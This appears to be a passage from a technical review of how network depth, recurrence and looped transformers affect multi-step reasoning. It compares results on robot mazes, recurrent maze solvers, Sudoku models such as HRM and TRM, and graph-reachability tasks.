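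### A different objective can replace layers

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 32 layers that beat 64-layer contrastive agents in 7 of 12 environments. Their critic predicts when the robot will reach the goal. For each future step t, it estimates h(t), the probability of arriving at that step if the robot has not arrived before. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after step t is

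S(t) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the critic's score is −Σ γᵗ S(t), where γ is the discount factor. The sooner the robot is likely to arrive, the higher the score. Attempts that never reach the goal also provide information, because they show that the journey takes longer than the time observed.

Rewarding only speed made the humanoid lunge at the goal and fall over. With a 32-layer network, it reached the goal every time but spent almost no time there. So the researchers counted an arrival only if the humanoid stayed for several steps in a row. Requiring 32 steps raised its time at the goal to nearly 600 of 1,000 steps.

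The survival agents spent about 800 steps at the goal in every standard ant maze, two to four times as many as the contrastive agents. When the researchers made Ant Big Maze four times larger and retrained both kinds of agent, the survival agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and the contrastive agents less than 30%. On Arm Push Easy, the survival agents needed only 4 layers to get a nearly perfect score, while the contrastive agents needed 16 to get a similar score. But the survival agents did poorly on Arm Push Hard, where they rarely discovered how to touch the cube.

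The survival and contrastive agents differed in more than their objectives. The survival agents mostly used a discount factor of 0.999, which gives a goal 200 steps away 82% of full weight, compared with 13% at 0.99. This may not explain much of the gain, because success rates stayed low when Park and colleagues tried 0.999 with contrastive agents on other long tasks. The survival critic also has an extra network that combines the outputs of its two encoders, whereas the contrastive critic only measures the distance between the two outputs.

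Other changes can save layers too:

- **Action sequences:** In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a 2-layer contrastive agent that learned from sequences of three actions did about as well as an ordinary 16-layer agent on Ant Hardest Maze.
- **Failure signals:** *Arrive and Survive* (2026) adds a one-bit signal that marks failures. With it, 8 layers matched or beat 64 on every task in its depth comparison, although Humanoid U-Maze kept improving up to 256 layers.
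- **Learned shortcuts:** *ANCRe* (2026) lets training choose the connections between layers, and a 16-layer network then matched or beat a standard one with 64.

The depth at which an ability appears therefore does not measure how many reasoning steps it requires. Wang and colleagues also found that later blocks in their deepest critics tended to add less to the vector than earlier ones, so a 1,024-layer network probably does not perform 1,024 equally important steps.

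### Planning or a better sense of distance?

In Ant U4-Maze, the agent has to start by moving away from the goal. Wang and colleagues mapped the critic's scores across the maze. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions near the start, apparently because they were close to the goal in a straight line, despite the wall between them. The 64-layer critic's scores were highest at the goal and fell gradually along the corridor.

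A simple U-shaped corridor shows why this matters. The start is at the top left and the goal at the bottom left, with a wall between them. Each number is a cell's distance from the goal:

```
Along the corridor        In a straight line

10   9   8   7   6        2.0  2.2  2.8  3.6  4.5
                 5                            4.1
 0   1   2   3   4        0.0  1.0  2.0  3.0  4.0
```

An agent that always moves to a neighbouring cell with a lower number reaches the goal with the left map but never leaves the start with the right one. It looks only one step ahead in both cases, so a better map is enough to make it succeed. Similarly, the networks that Roy and Saparov trained on grid graphs could avoid following edges by learning coordinates for the vertices.

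Such a map is especially useful in these tasks. Bortkiewicz and colleagues prepared a few fixed mazes, each with a list of possible goals. According to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), Ant U-Maze has one starting cell and six goal cells on a 5 × 5 grid. Park and colleagues' list of observations for these tasks does not include the walls, so the network has to learn the layout from experience and store it in its parameters.

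After training, the actor alone chooses each action in a single pass. It could still be searching internally, but Wang and colleagues didn't test for this. They mapped the critic's scores and showed that deep encoders spread states near the goal farther apart than shallow ones do. They did not look for a planned route inside the actor or try to change one, two tests that researchers ran on the Sokoban networks.

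Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence that contrastive agents don't plan far ahead on their own. Their method uses a formula to place waypoints between the encoded start and the encoded goal, and the actor heads for one waypoint at a time. In mazes, the waypoints corresponded to places along the route, so the encodings contain information about the path. But when the actor was given only the final goal, it made little progress on stacking eight cubes and did worse in Ant U5-Maze. If the actor had been planning well internally, the waypoints should have helped less.

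### Tests that could separate the two

Testing the agent on unseen mazes would show whether it can work out a route. This would be unfair to the current agents, because they do not observe the walls. Researchers would have to show the agent a map, train it on many layouts and test it on new ones with long detours, where stored distances from another maze would not help. If deeper networks still did better on longer routes, they would probably be using lookahead computation, though not necessarily search.

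Another test is to give a trained agent more computation before it acts. This requires a network that can repeat its layers, which the 1,024-layer networks cannot do. In the closest experiment, *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that repeat one block a set number of times. More repetitions raised success up to tenfold on some box-moving and manipulation tasks but only marginally in mazes, as we would expect if a learned distance is enough for a fixed maze. However, the paper fixed the number of repetitions during training, so its results don't show whether a trained agent could use extra ones. Small networks that repeatedly process a picture of a maze can be tested both on new mazes and with extra passes added after training.

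## Small networks applied repeatedly to mazes and puzzles

A convolutional network with fewer than a million parameters, trained only on small mazes, can solve most mazes that have 500 times as many pixels. It applies one block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can add passes after training without adding parameters. Every test maze is new and fully visible in the input, so stored distances cannot explain the result, although they could explain the results in the robot mazes. The network clearly uses information from many steps away, but it seems to do so by erasing dead ends, a method that doesn't compare routes. Larger networks applied repeatedly can solve very hard Sudoku puzzles, but researchers disagree about whether they do so by reasoning or guessing.

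### From small mazes to larger ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels. Each network receives a picture of the maze and marks each pixel as on or off the shortest path. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

Their recurrent network starts with one layer, applies a block of four layers repeatedly, and ends with three layers. The feedforward network has the same layout, but each block has its own parameters. Both solved over 97% of new 9 × 9 mazes. The table shows how many 13 × 13 mazes each solved when both applied the same number of layers.

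| Layers applied | Passes through the block | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 8% |
| 24 | 5 | 14% | 12% |
| 28 | 6 | 20% | 15% |
| 36 | 8 | 23% | 18% |
| 44 | 10 | 30% | 23% |

The recurrent network did better than the feedforward network at every depth, although it has fewer parameters and uses about the same computation. Unlike the feedforward network, it can also run extra passes after training. A recurrent network trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and five extra passes raised this above 70%.

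When the researchers trained both kinds of network directly on the larger 13 × 13 mazes, both solved over 97% of new ones. Repetition therefore wasn't necessary for solving mazes of this size, but it helped the network extend a method learned on smaller ones. This is probably because a block that runs many times has to learn a step that is useful at every stage.

Adding separate layers did not have the same effect. In another task, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Feedforward networks with up to 528 layers, trained on 32-bit strings, solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings. Recurrent networks solved more than 90% of longer strings when they ran for extra passes.

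### Overthinking

Extra passes can also make an answer worse. In one maze, the network of Schwarzschild and colleagues had the right answer by the seventh pass, but a few pixels had changed by the ninth. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) use the term "overthinking" for the drop in accuracy when a network runs for more passes than the problem needs. They made two changes to prevent it.

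The first change, which they call recall, feeds the maze back in at every pass. If x is the maze, φₖ is the network's internal state after k passes, and r is the repeated block, then

```
φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁)          without recall
φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)       with recall
```

Without recall, the network receives the maze as input only at the start. It cannot recover any detail that its state loses, and small errors build up over hundreds of passes.

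The second change is to train the network from intermediate states. The training program runs the block for a random number of passes, n, without using them to adjust the parameters. It then runs k more passes from the resulting state and trains the network to give the right answer at the end. The network can't learn a step that works only on, say, the fifth pass, because it isn't given the number of earlier passes. It also learns to repair states that contain errors.

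All the networks in the next table trained on 9 × 9 mazes, with at most 30 passes. The feedforward network has as many layers as a recurrent network running 30 passes.

| Network | 13 × 13 mazes solved | 59 × 59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent, intermediate states | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 83% |
| Recurrent, recall and intermediate states | 99.9% | 97% |

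Recall helped more than training from intermediate states, which helped only when the network also had recall. These averages exclude the one in five networks with recall that did not reach 99% accuracy in training.

The comparison is less even on 59 × 59 mazes than on smaller ones. The best recurrent networks ran for nearly 1,000 passes, while the feedforward network has 124 layers. Each layer can move information by only one pixel, so the feedforward network cannot trace a corridor pixel by pixel if it is longer than 124 pixels. However, the feedforward network has many more parameters, with about 18 million in its 30 separate blocks compared with 0.78 million in the recurrent network.

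With 2,000 passes, the best design solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201 pixels. In 20 of the 26 failures, it got only one pixel wrong.

Recall also lets the network recover from interference. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on one maze for 50 passes, then replaced each network's internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze at least 97% of the time, while those without it never did.

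Repetition helped less in chess. The researchers trained networks to find the best move in easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The best recurrent network solved 83% of the harder puzzles and the feedforward network solved 61%, but the feedforward network was already 11 percentage points behind on the easy ones. Extra passes did little to close the gap in accuracy between easy and hard puzzles.

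### Filling in dead ends

A maze solver can work without considering any route as a whole. Dead-end filling looks at each open cell other than the start and the goal. If the cell has only one open neighbour, the algorithm turns it into a wall. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the maze below, S is the start and G is the goal. The numbers on the right show the pass on which each cell disappears, and the dots show what remains:

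```
Maze            Filling order

#########       #########
#S  # #G#       #S..#1#G#
### # # #       ###.#2#.#
# #     #       #1#.....#
# # #####       #2#6#####
#       #       #3454321#
#########       #########
```

On the first pass, the algorithm fills the ends of three corridors. The two long corridors at the bottom then shrink towards each other. The algorithm fills the cell where they meet on the fifth pass and the last cell joining them to the correct path on the sixth, leaving only the path from S to G.

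Each step of the algorithm uses only a cell and its four neighbours, which suits a convolutional network, and larger mazes take more passes. This is lookahead computation, because information about a blocked corridor spreads back to the junction leading into it. But the algorithm never compares routes, so it is not search. It could still pass the behavioural tests for planning that Guez and colleagues proposed, since it handles a vast range of layouts and benefits from extra time.

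### Mazes that break the method

The network of Bansal and colleagues was trained only on mazes that had exactly one route between any two points and a start with one open neighbour. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested it on mazes that broke these rules.

When they only made the mazes larger, the network solved every one, up to 99 × 99 pixels, with 3,000 passes. When they removed some walls to create loops, accuracy fell sharply, and running more than 30 passes didn't help. Dead-end filling has the same weakness. Here is the earlier maze with one more opening:

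```
Maze with loop  What remains

#########       #########
#S  # #G#       #S..###G#
### # # #       ###.###.#
# #     #       ###.....#
# # # ###       ###.#.###
#       #       ###...###
#########       #########
```

Dead-end filling leaves the whole loop in place because every cell on it has at least two open neighbours. A solver that compared routes would remove the detour at the bottom. The trained network, like dead-end filling, left loops in its answers. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

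The network does not completely match dead-end filling, though. Dead-end filling still works in a maze without loops when the start has more than one open neighbour, but the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes of this kind fell from 100% to 72%. The accuracy of a second network, designed to run until its state stops changing, fell from 100% to 94%. Both had apparently come to rely on a detail of the training mazes that is irrelevant to finding a path.

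Adding a few loops to the training mazes greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops. But the retrained networks generalised less well to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm. A network that solves much larger problems when given more time has therefore not necessarily learned to search. The original mazes each had only one route, so training did not require the network to compare routes.

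Bansal and colleagues thought their networks avoided overthinking by settling into a fixed state. Knutson and colleagues found that on most mazes the internal state instead ends up alternating between two values, while the answer stays correct. The network only needs to stay in states that produce the right output.

### Hard Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles

Search is more useful in Sudoku. The solver must fill a 9 × 9 grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or 3 × 3 box. In *Sudoku-Extreme*, the benchmark used in the following experiments, a program that applies logic before guessing still abandons an average of 22 guesses per puzzle.

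Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the benchmark along with a network of 27 million parameters, known as HRM. It consists of two transformers with four layers each. The low-level one updates a working state z_L, and the high-level one updates a state z_H that produces the answer. With x as the puzzle, one round is

```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)     twice
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)         once
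```

Each segment consists of two rounds and applies 24 layers in sequence. The network runs up to 16 segments, or 384 layers in total. In a training method called deep supervision, the network gives an answer after every segment, and the program compares that answer with the solution and updates the parameters. Each segment starts from the state that the last one left, but the training signal does not pass back to earlier segments.

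HRM trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and solved 55.0% of new ones. On *Maze-Hard*, which has 1,000 training mazes of 30 × 30 cells with shortest paths of more than 110 steps, it scored 74.5%. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass scored 0% on both. The figure of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles is somewhat misleading because the researchers also trained on 1,000 shuffled copies of each, or about a million examples. Each copy is a new valid puzzle made by swapping digits or rearranging rows in permitted ways.

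"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" compared depth with width by training ordinary transformers on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles. Making the transformers wider did not help. Adding layers helped only up to a point, and the paper's own model, HRM, did much better than the deepest transformer.

### Fewer layers and more repetition

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two transformers with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a proposed answer and a working state. It updates the working state six times, then the answer once, and repeats this cycle three times before each comparison with the solution. Each comparison therefore follows 42 layers applied in sequence. The Sudoku version of the network has 5 million parameters.

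TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles. The table shows what happened when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of the design.

| Change | Parameters | Layers applied per supervision step | Sudoku solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Four layers, half as many updates of the working state | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| Separate networks for the answer and the working state | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
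| Two updates of the working state and two cycles | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Attention between cells instead of a fixed mixing layer | 7 million | 42 | 74.7% |
| Training signal reaches only the last updates | 5 million | 42 | 56.5% |

Doubling the number of layers made the network worse, even though the larger network applied slightly more layers in sequence. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, since a larger network can more easily memorize a small set of puzzles, so the result may not hold when data are plentiful. In Sokoban, which had many training levels, separate modules did better than a single repeated one.

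More repetition raised accuracy only up to a point. TRM's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the fewest updates tested to 87.4% with the standard number, then fell to between 84% and 86% when the network applied 72 or 84 layers per step. HRM similarly levelled off at around 60%.

The largest effect in the table comes from how many updates the training signal passes back through. In HRM, it passes through only the last update of each transformer, while in TRM it passes through a full cycle of seven updates. Restricting TRM's signal to the last updates lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, although the network kept the same parameters and depth. Much of TRM's advantage over HRM thus comes from how well training finds a solution rather than from what the network can compute.

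On the 30 × 30 mazes in *Maze-Hard*, TRM with attention scored 85.3%, compared with 74.5% for HRM. The comparison is less controlled because TRM also trained on rotated and reflected copies of the mazes and HRM did not. The version of TRM without attention, which did better on Sudoku, solved none of the mazes. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that *Maze-Hard* can mark a valid route as wrong if the answer key contains a different one, and uses mazes with a single solution instead.

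### Separating recursion, supervision and augmentation

HRM became widely known for its results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, examined which parts of the system produced these results. It replaced HRM's two interacting transformers with an ordinary one of the same size and kept everything else the same. The score stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's.

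The number of segments mattered much more. Going from one to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Training the model to improve its own answers evidently made its first answer better, so the gain from extra segments does not measure reasoning at test time.

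Extra copies of the training puzzles also helped, but HRM needed far fewer than the 1,000 per puzzle that Wang, Li and colleagues used. With 300 it performed almost as well, and with 30 it came within 4% of the best score. ARC Prize ran these tests only on ARC-AGI. On that benchmark, HRM also needs a label identifying each puzzle, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data.

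In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) raised HRM's Sudoku score from 55.0% to 96.9% without changing its architecture. They first added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. They then gave the network several attempts at each test puzzle by relabelling the digits in nine ways and using ten versions of the network saved during training. They chose the final answer by majority vote among the attempts the network marked as finished.

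| Source of the gain | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a segment | HRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Repetition within a supervision step | TRM, Sudoku | 63.2% | 87.4% |
| Supervision over several segments | HRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 19% | 39% |
| Training signal through a full cycle | TRM, Sudoku | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| Easier copies of training puzzles | HRM, Sudoku | 55.0% | 59.9% |
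| Voting over many attempts | HRM with easier copies, Sudoku | 59.9% | 96.9% |

Repetition within a step made little difference on ARC-AGI but a large difference on Sudoku, which is consistent with Sudoku requiring longer chains of deduction. The 96.9% is not directly comparable with TRM's 87.4%, because TRM had only one attempt at each puzzle. All the Sudoku experiments used the shuffled training copies, so they do not show how much those copies contribute.

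### Reasoning or guessing?

Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on an individual puzzle drops quickly at first, then barely changes for many segments. On some puzzles it then falls to zero almost at once, and on others it never does. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from one segment to the next, which makes HRM appear to improve its answer gradually. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is instead guessing, because it settles on a plausible grid and stays there until it happens to jump to another.

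Ren and Liu also examined where HRM gets stuck. In the example they analysed, the wrong grid had fewer repeated digits than the grids around it, so the network would have to pass through grids with more repeated digits to reach the solution. This behaviour resembles that of a method that reduces conflicts step by step, though they say it is too early to conclude that HRM works this way.

HRM also overthinks nearly finished puzzles. On Sudoku grids with only one row or one cell left blank, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never found a single missing digit. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving such a grid alone. Training on the easier copies removed this failure, much as shorter branches made star graphs learnable. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes newer designs that address the instability directly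 by training the network to settle into correct solutions.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, conclude instead that HRM gradually refines a solution. On Sudoku, preventing updates to the high-level state after the start lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and stopping them later lowered it less. But sudden jumps at different times in different puzzles would produce the same gradual average, so Ren and Liu's curves for single puzzles are better evidence on this point. Rodrigues and Kang do confirm that repetition matters more than the two-part design, since an ordinary transformer run 16 times solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM.

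A series of guesses could count as search if the network evaluated each one and used the result to choose the next. Neither study found a mechanism that does this. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts such as broken Sudoku rules from HRM's states with about 90% accuracy, but erasing that information affected the answers no more than erasing random information. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, editing the plan that a probe had found changed the networks' moves.

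Wang, Li and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate answers on mazes looked as though it explored several paths at once and then eliminated the bad ones. Rodrigues and Kang found that the route is mostly settled after the first update, which takes at most 24 layers. The paths are more than 110 steps long, so the network cannot be tracing them one cell per layer. Attention can connect distant cells directly, and path doubling, which doubles the length of the known path segments each round, would need only about seven rounds. Neither study tested whether HRM uses path doubling.

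## Looped transformers on graph and multi-step reasoning tasks

Like the maze networks, looped transformers run one block of layers many times, but they use the architecture of today's language models. On tasks that require following a chain of steps, looping helps in two ways. Training sometimes finds a method that it misses with a deep ordinary transformer, and a trained model can handle longer chains by running more passes. The evidence for the second benefit is stronger, although extra passes stop helping after a certain number. Nearly all of these tasks involve either following a single chain or deciding whether two vertices are connected, so solving them requires lookahead computation but not search.

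### Two fair comparisons

A looped transformer applies the same block of k layers L times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Saunshi and colleagues compare this k × L model with a k-layer model, which has the same number of parameters, and with a kL-layer model, which needs about the same amount of computation. The kL-layer model could match the looped one by repeating the same parameters in every block of k layers, so the looped model can beat it only if sharing parameters leads training to a better solution.

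They trained models on three tasks. The first is adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second is the k-hop task from the theory section, with 32 hops through a string of 256 letters. The third is solving arithmetic problems written in symbols, where some values depend on others.

| Task | Looped model | Shallow, equal parameters | Looped | Deep, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 × 12 | 0% | 99.6% | 100% |
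| Adding 32 numbers | 2 × 6 | 38.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 32 hops | 1 × 6 | 49.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 1 × 8 | 24.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 2 × 4 | 54.0% | 73.6% | 73.2% |

A single layer run repeatedly did about as well as a stack of separate layers, so these problems require depth but not many parameters. The experiments did not test problems longer than those in training.

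Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens. A 12-layer model run twice predicted text less accurately and recalled fewer facts than a 24-layer model, but it scored 34.3% on math word problems, compared with 29.3% for the 24-layer model. The weaker text prediction fits the scaling law of Schwethelm and colleagues, in which running a block four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks. On a set of simple reasoning tests, a 4-layer model run six times scored 56.9%, compared with 47.5% for the 24-layer model. But even the hardest of these tests have only one intermediate step (if a = 1 and c = a, what is c?), so they provide little evidence about long chains.

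Models can gain from this without sharing parameters completely. When researchers trained a 24-layer model with separate parameters but rewarded it for keeping successive blocks of four layers similar, its math score rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and it predicted text as well as before.

### Learning chains that deeper transformers miss

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found a task that looped models learn more easily than deep ones. The network reads the edges of a 16-vertex cycle in random order and must name the vertex a given number of steps (up to 15) from a starting vertex. Training begins with one-step questions and gradually adds longer ones. The table shows how many of five seeds learned all 15 lengths.

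| Learning rate | 4 layers run eight times (3.2 million parameters) | 32 separate layers (25.7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

If Sesodia and colleagues had tried only the highest learning rate, the deep model would have seemed unable to learn the task. Looping made training succeed over a wider range of learning rates, but it was not needed to learn the task. This strengthens the concern that using a single learning rate held back Saparov and colleagues' larger networks.

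Unlike the deep models, the looped models also started with some parameters set to zero, so parameter sharing may not explain the whole difference. Neither model did well on cycles of 32 vertices, where going backward is never a shorter route. The deep model learned one step in each of three runs. The looped model learned six steps in one run, one in another and none in the third.

Probes showed that the two kinds of model solved the task differently. In most seeds, the looped model moved along the cycle by about one vertex per pass when it had enough passes. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state partway through with one from a prompt that had a different starting vertex, it completed that prompt's walk instead. In the 32-layer model trained at the lower learning rate, probes could hardly read any vertex beyond the start until about layer 25. On a four-step problem, the three intermediate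 vertices and the answer then all became readable within a few layers.

Looping can also help a model combine facts stored in its parameters. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a transformer has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. An ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones. If training never used a fact as a second step, the model may have stored it only in the early layers, which have already run by the time the model needs it. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so it can use any stored fact at either step.

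To test this, they trained models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. They left 5% of the facts out of the training questions, then tested the models on questions that combined two of those facts. Ordinary transformers with four or eight layers failed completely. A four-layer transformer whose layers were run twice learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one whose layers were run four times needed about 2,000. The looped models learned this long after they had memorized the training questions, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

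### Longer chains and extra passes

Kohli and colleagues then trained models on longer chains of facts, adding the next length whenever a model reached 95% accuracy on the current one. An ordinary four-layer transformer learned chains of two or three steps, while a model that ran four layers eight times learned chains of 16 steps. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than the four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped models of the same depth. A model trained with a random number of passes, between two and eight, learned chains of more than 20 steps.

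The model with random passes used most of its training to find the method. It took over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of four steps, then relatively few more to reach 19 steps.

When the models ran as many passes as in training, none could handle chains much longer than those it had learned. Extra passes at test time helped only the models trained with more than four passes. But models trained with more passes had also learned longer chains, so the researchers ran another experiment in which all the models trained on chains of up to 12 steps. With extra passes at test time, a model trained with six passes reached 14 steps, and models trained with eight passes, or with a random number up to eight, reached 19.

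Overthinking, which also affected some maze networks, limits this gain. The model with random passes stopped improving after about 15 passes. In every model, the correct answer's score rose above its closest competitor's, peaked, and then fell. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the problems that needed the most passes were also the most easily damaged by extra ones. Kohli and colleagues report that feeding the input back in at every pass, which helped the maze networks, did not solve overthinking here.

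Models with six or eight layers in the block did not clearly extrapolate better than models with four. The ratio of the longest chain a model could handle to the longest it had learned was not consistently higher with the larger blocks.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also appear to extrapolate. In an earlier version of the data, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to handle chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues swapped internal states between prompts and found that the models' answers depended mainly on the last few relations in the chain, which were often enough to determine the correct answer. They then removed this shortcut by changing the data so that each relation links different entities to different entities.

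How far an extra pass extends a chain depends on how the model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to track a running product of permutations, the task Merrill and Sabharwal used to compare depth with width. On permutations of four objects, each pass extended the correct part of the answer by a fixed number of positions, which was about the minimum needed to cover the sequence in the passes available during training. Models trained with as many passes as positions gained about one position per pass, and those trained with a quarter as many gained about four.

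Looped models therefore did not learn the faster parallel method, which needs only logarithmic depth and which ordinary transformers learned on this task. A step-by-step method is slower but easy to continue with more passes. For sequences of 32 permutations, small models trained with about eight passes got 69% of positions right after eight passes, 97% after 16, and 78% after 48.

### Reachability, logic and family relations

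In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a single repeated layer to decide whether a directed graph contains a path from one vertex to another. The training paths had one to five edges, and the model ran five to eight passes. A mask lets each vertex receive information only from its neighbours, so information crosses at most one edge per pass.

The model solved problems with paths of up to eight edges when it had at least as many passes as edges. With one pass fewer, it did no better than chance. It failed at ten edges, even with 20 passes. Doubling the width raised accuracy at ten edges to 84%, so width can affect how far a looped model extrapolates.

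On paths of 6, 8, 10 and 12 edges, the looped model averaged 75% accuracy and an ordinary transformer with about four times the parameters averaged 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary transformer scored 77% at six edges and was at chance beyond that. Its parameter count suggests that it had only five or six layers. If it used the same mask, information from eight edges away could not have reached the vertex that needed it. Both models solved every problem of the lengths used in training, so the comparison shows that adding passes helps but gives no evidence that looping made the method easier to learn.

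On two other tasks, Chen's looped models came within two points of ordinary transformers with 4 to 6.4 times the parameters. In the first, models evaluate nested true-or-false expressions. After training on expressions up to eight levels deep, the looped model scored 95% on deeper ones and the ordinary transformer scored 97%, so extrapolation did not require extra passes. In the second, models check a claimed family relation against a shuffled list of sentences. The looped model scored only 60% on longer chains, not far above guessing, so the small gap on this task is weak evidence that looping can replace parameters.

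Chen also trained the model to give the right answer after every pass. On paths of 12 edges, it then scored between 65% and 70% after a single pass, when information could have crossed at most one edge. It had probably learned a shortcut, such as estimating from the number of edges whether a path is likely. Its accuracy on ten-edge paths fell to chance, even when the early answers made up only a tenth of the training objective. Checking intermediate answers had helped the Sudoku networks, but here it rewarded the model for guessing before it had the information it needed.

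### The test-depth window

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why extra passes can first help and then do harm. Their model receives an undirected graph with N vertices and must label every pair as connected or not. The input is a table P of the probabilities for one step of a random walk, in which a walker stays at its vertex at least half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbour. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities after more steps.

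Each pass cubes the table, so t passes cover 3ᵗ steps. This is the same tripling that Ye and colleagues found in their simplified transformer. The state after t passes is

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where E is a table with 1/N in every entry, and γ is a single number that summarizes what the model has learned. If γ is 1, the model simulates the walk exactly. After training with K passes, γ is usually slightly below 1. The walk has not fully spread through each connected part by then, and moving the output a little towards E reduces the average error.

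The model classifies two vertices as connected if their entry, after rescaling, exceeds a threshold. With too few passes, a walker starting at one end of a long path is unlikely to have reached the other end, so the model misses the connection. With too many, the factor multiplying the graph's own structure shrinks towards zero and the output approaches E, in which all pairs look equally connected. The model then classifies vertices in separate parts of the graph as connected.

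For a threshold of 1/2, Yang and colleagues prove that a fully trained model labels every pair correctly after T passes if

```
T > log₃ [ ln(3s) / (−ln ρ) ]
T < log₃ [ 1 + (3ᴷ − 1) · ln(1 + N/s) / ln(1 + δ/κ) ]
```

Here s is the number of vertices in the largest connected part of the test graph, and ρ is closer to 1 when the walk spreads through that part more slowly. For the training graphs, δ measures the walk's remaining error after K passes, and κ is the average number of connected parts, minus one. The lower limit depends only on the test graph, while the upper limit also depends on training.

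In their example, a model trains with three passes on graphs made of eight paths of four vertices, and the test graph has two paths of 16 vertices. The formulas guarantee a correct answer with 6 to 10 passes. In the illustrated run, the model labeled every pair correctly after six passes. It missed connections when it ran too few passes and added false ones when it ran too many.

They also trained models with two, three and four passes on 8,192 random graphs of 128 vertices, averaging about 0.8 edges per vertex. They tested each model on 512 new graphs at each of three densities, the highest averaging three edges per vertex. Accuracy rose and then fell as they added passes, and models trained with more passes stayed accurate over a wider range. The models also succeeded at some depths outside the guaranteed window, so the formulas understate the range of depths that work.

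A single extra pass in training can make a large difference. In another experiment, the models trained on graphs with 8,192 vertices, divided into paths of 13. The table shows the longest paths they could handle with the number of test passes that worked best.

| Passes in training | Longest paths solved (vertices) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 (the longest tested) |

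But more passes can also make training harder. With one choice of starting parameters and a fixed compute budget, models with up to four passes reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved. Starting with γ closer to 1 made the deeper models trainable, but they could then solve fairly hard graphs even before training.

This is possible because the architecture already contains most of the method. Each pass cubes the table regardless of what the model learns, so training only has to adjust γ. The theorem therefore shows how far a learned method extends, but doesn't explain how an ordinary transformer would discover it. It also assumes a simplified form of attention and no feed-forward stage, so the exact limits may not apply to standard looped transformers.

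### From following chains to choosing between branches

None of these tasks requires a model to choose a route. Each vertex in a cycle has only one next vertex, and Kohli and colleagues' questions name the relation to follow at each step. The graphs in the connectivity tasks can branch, but a model can spread information along every edge at once.

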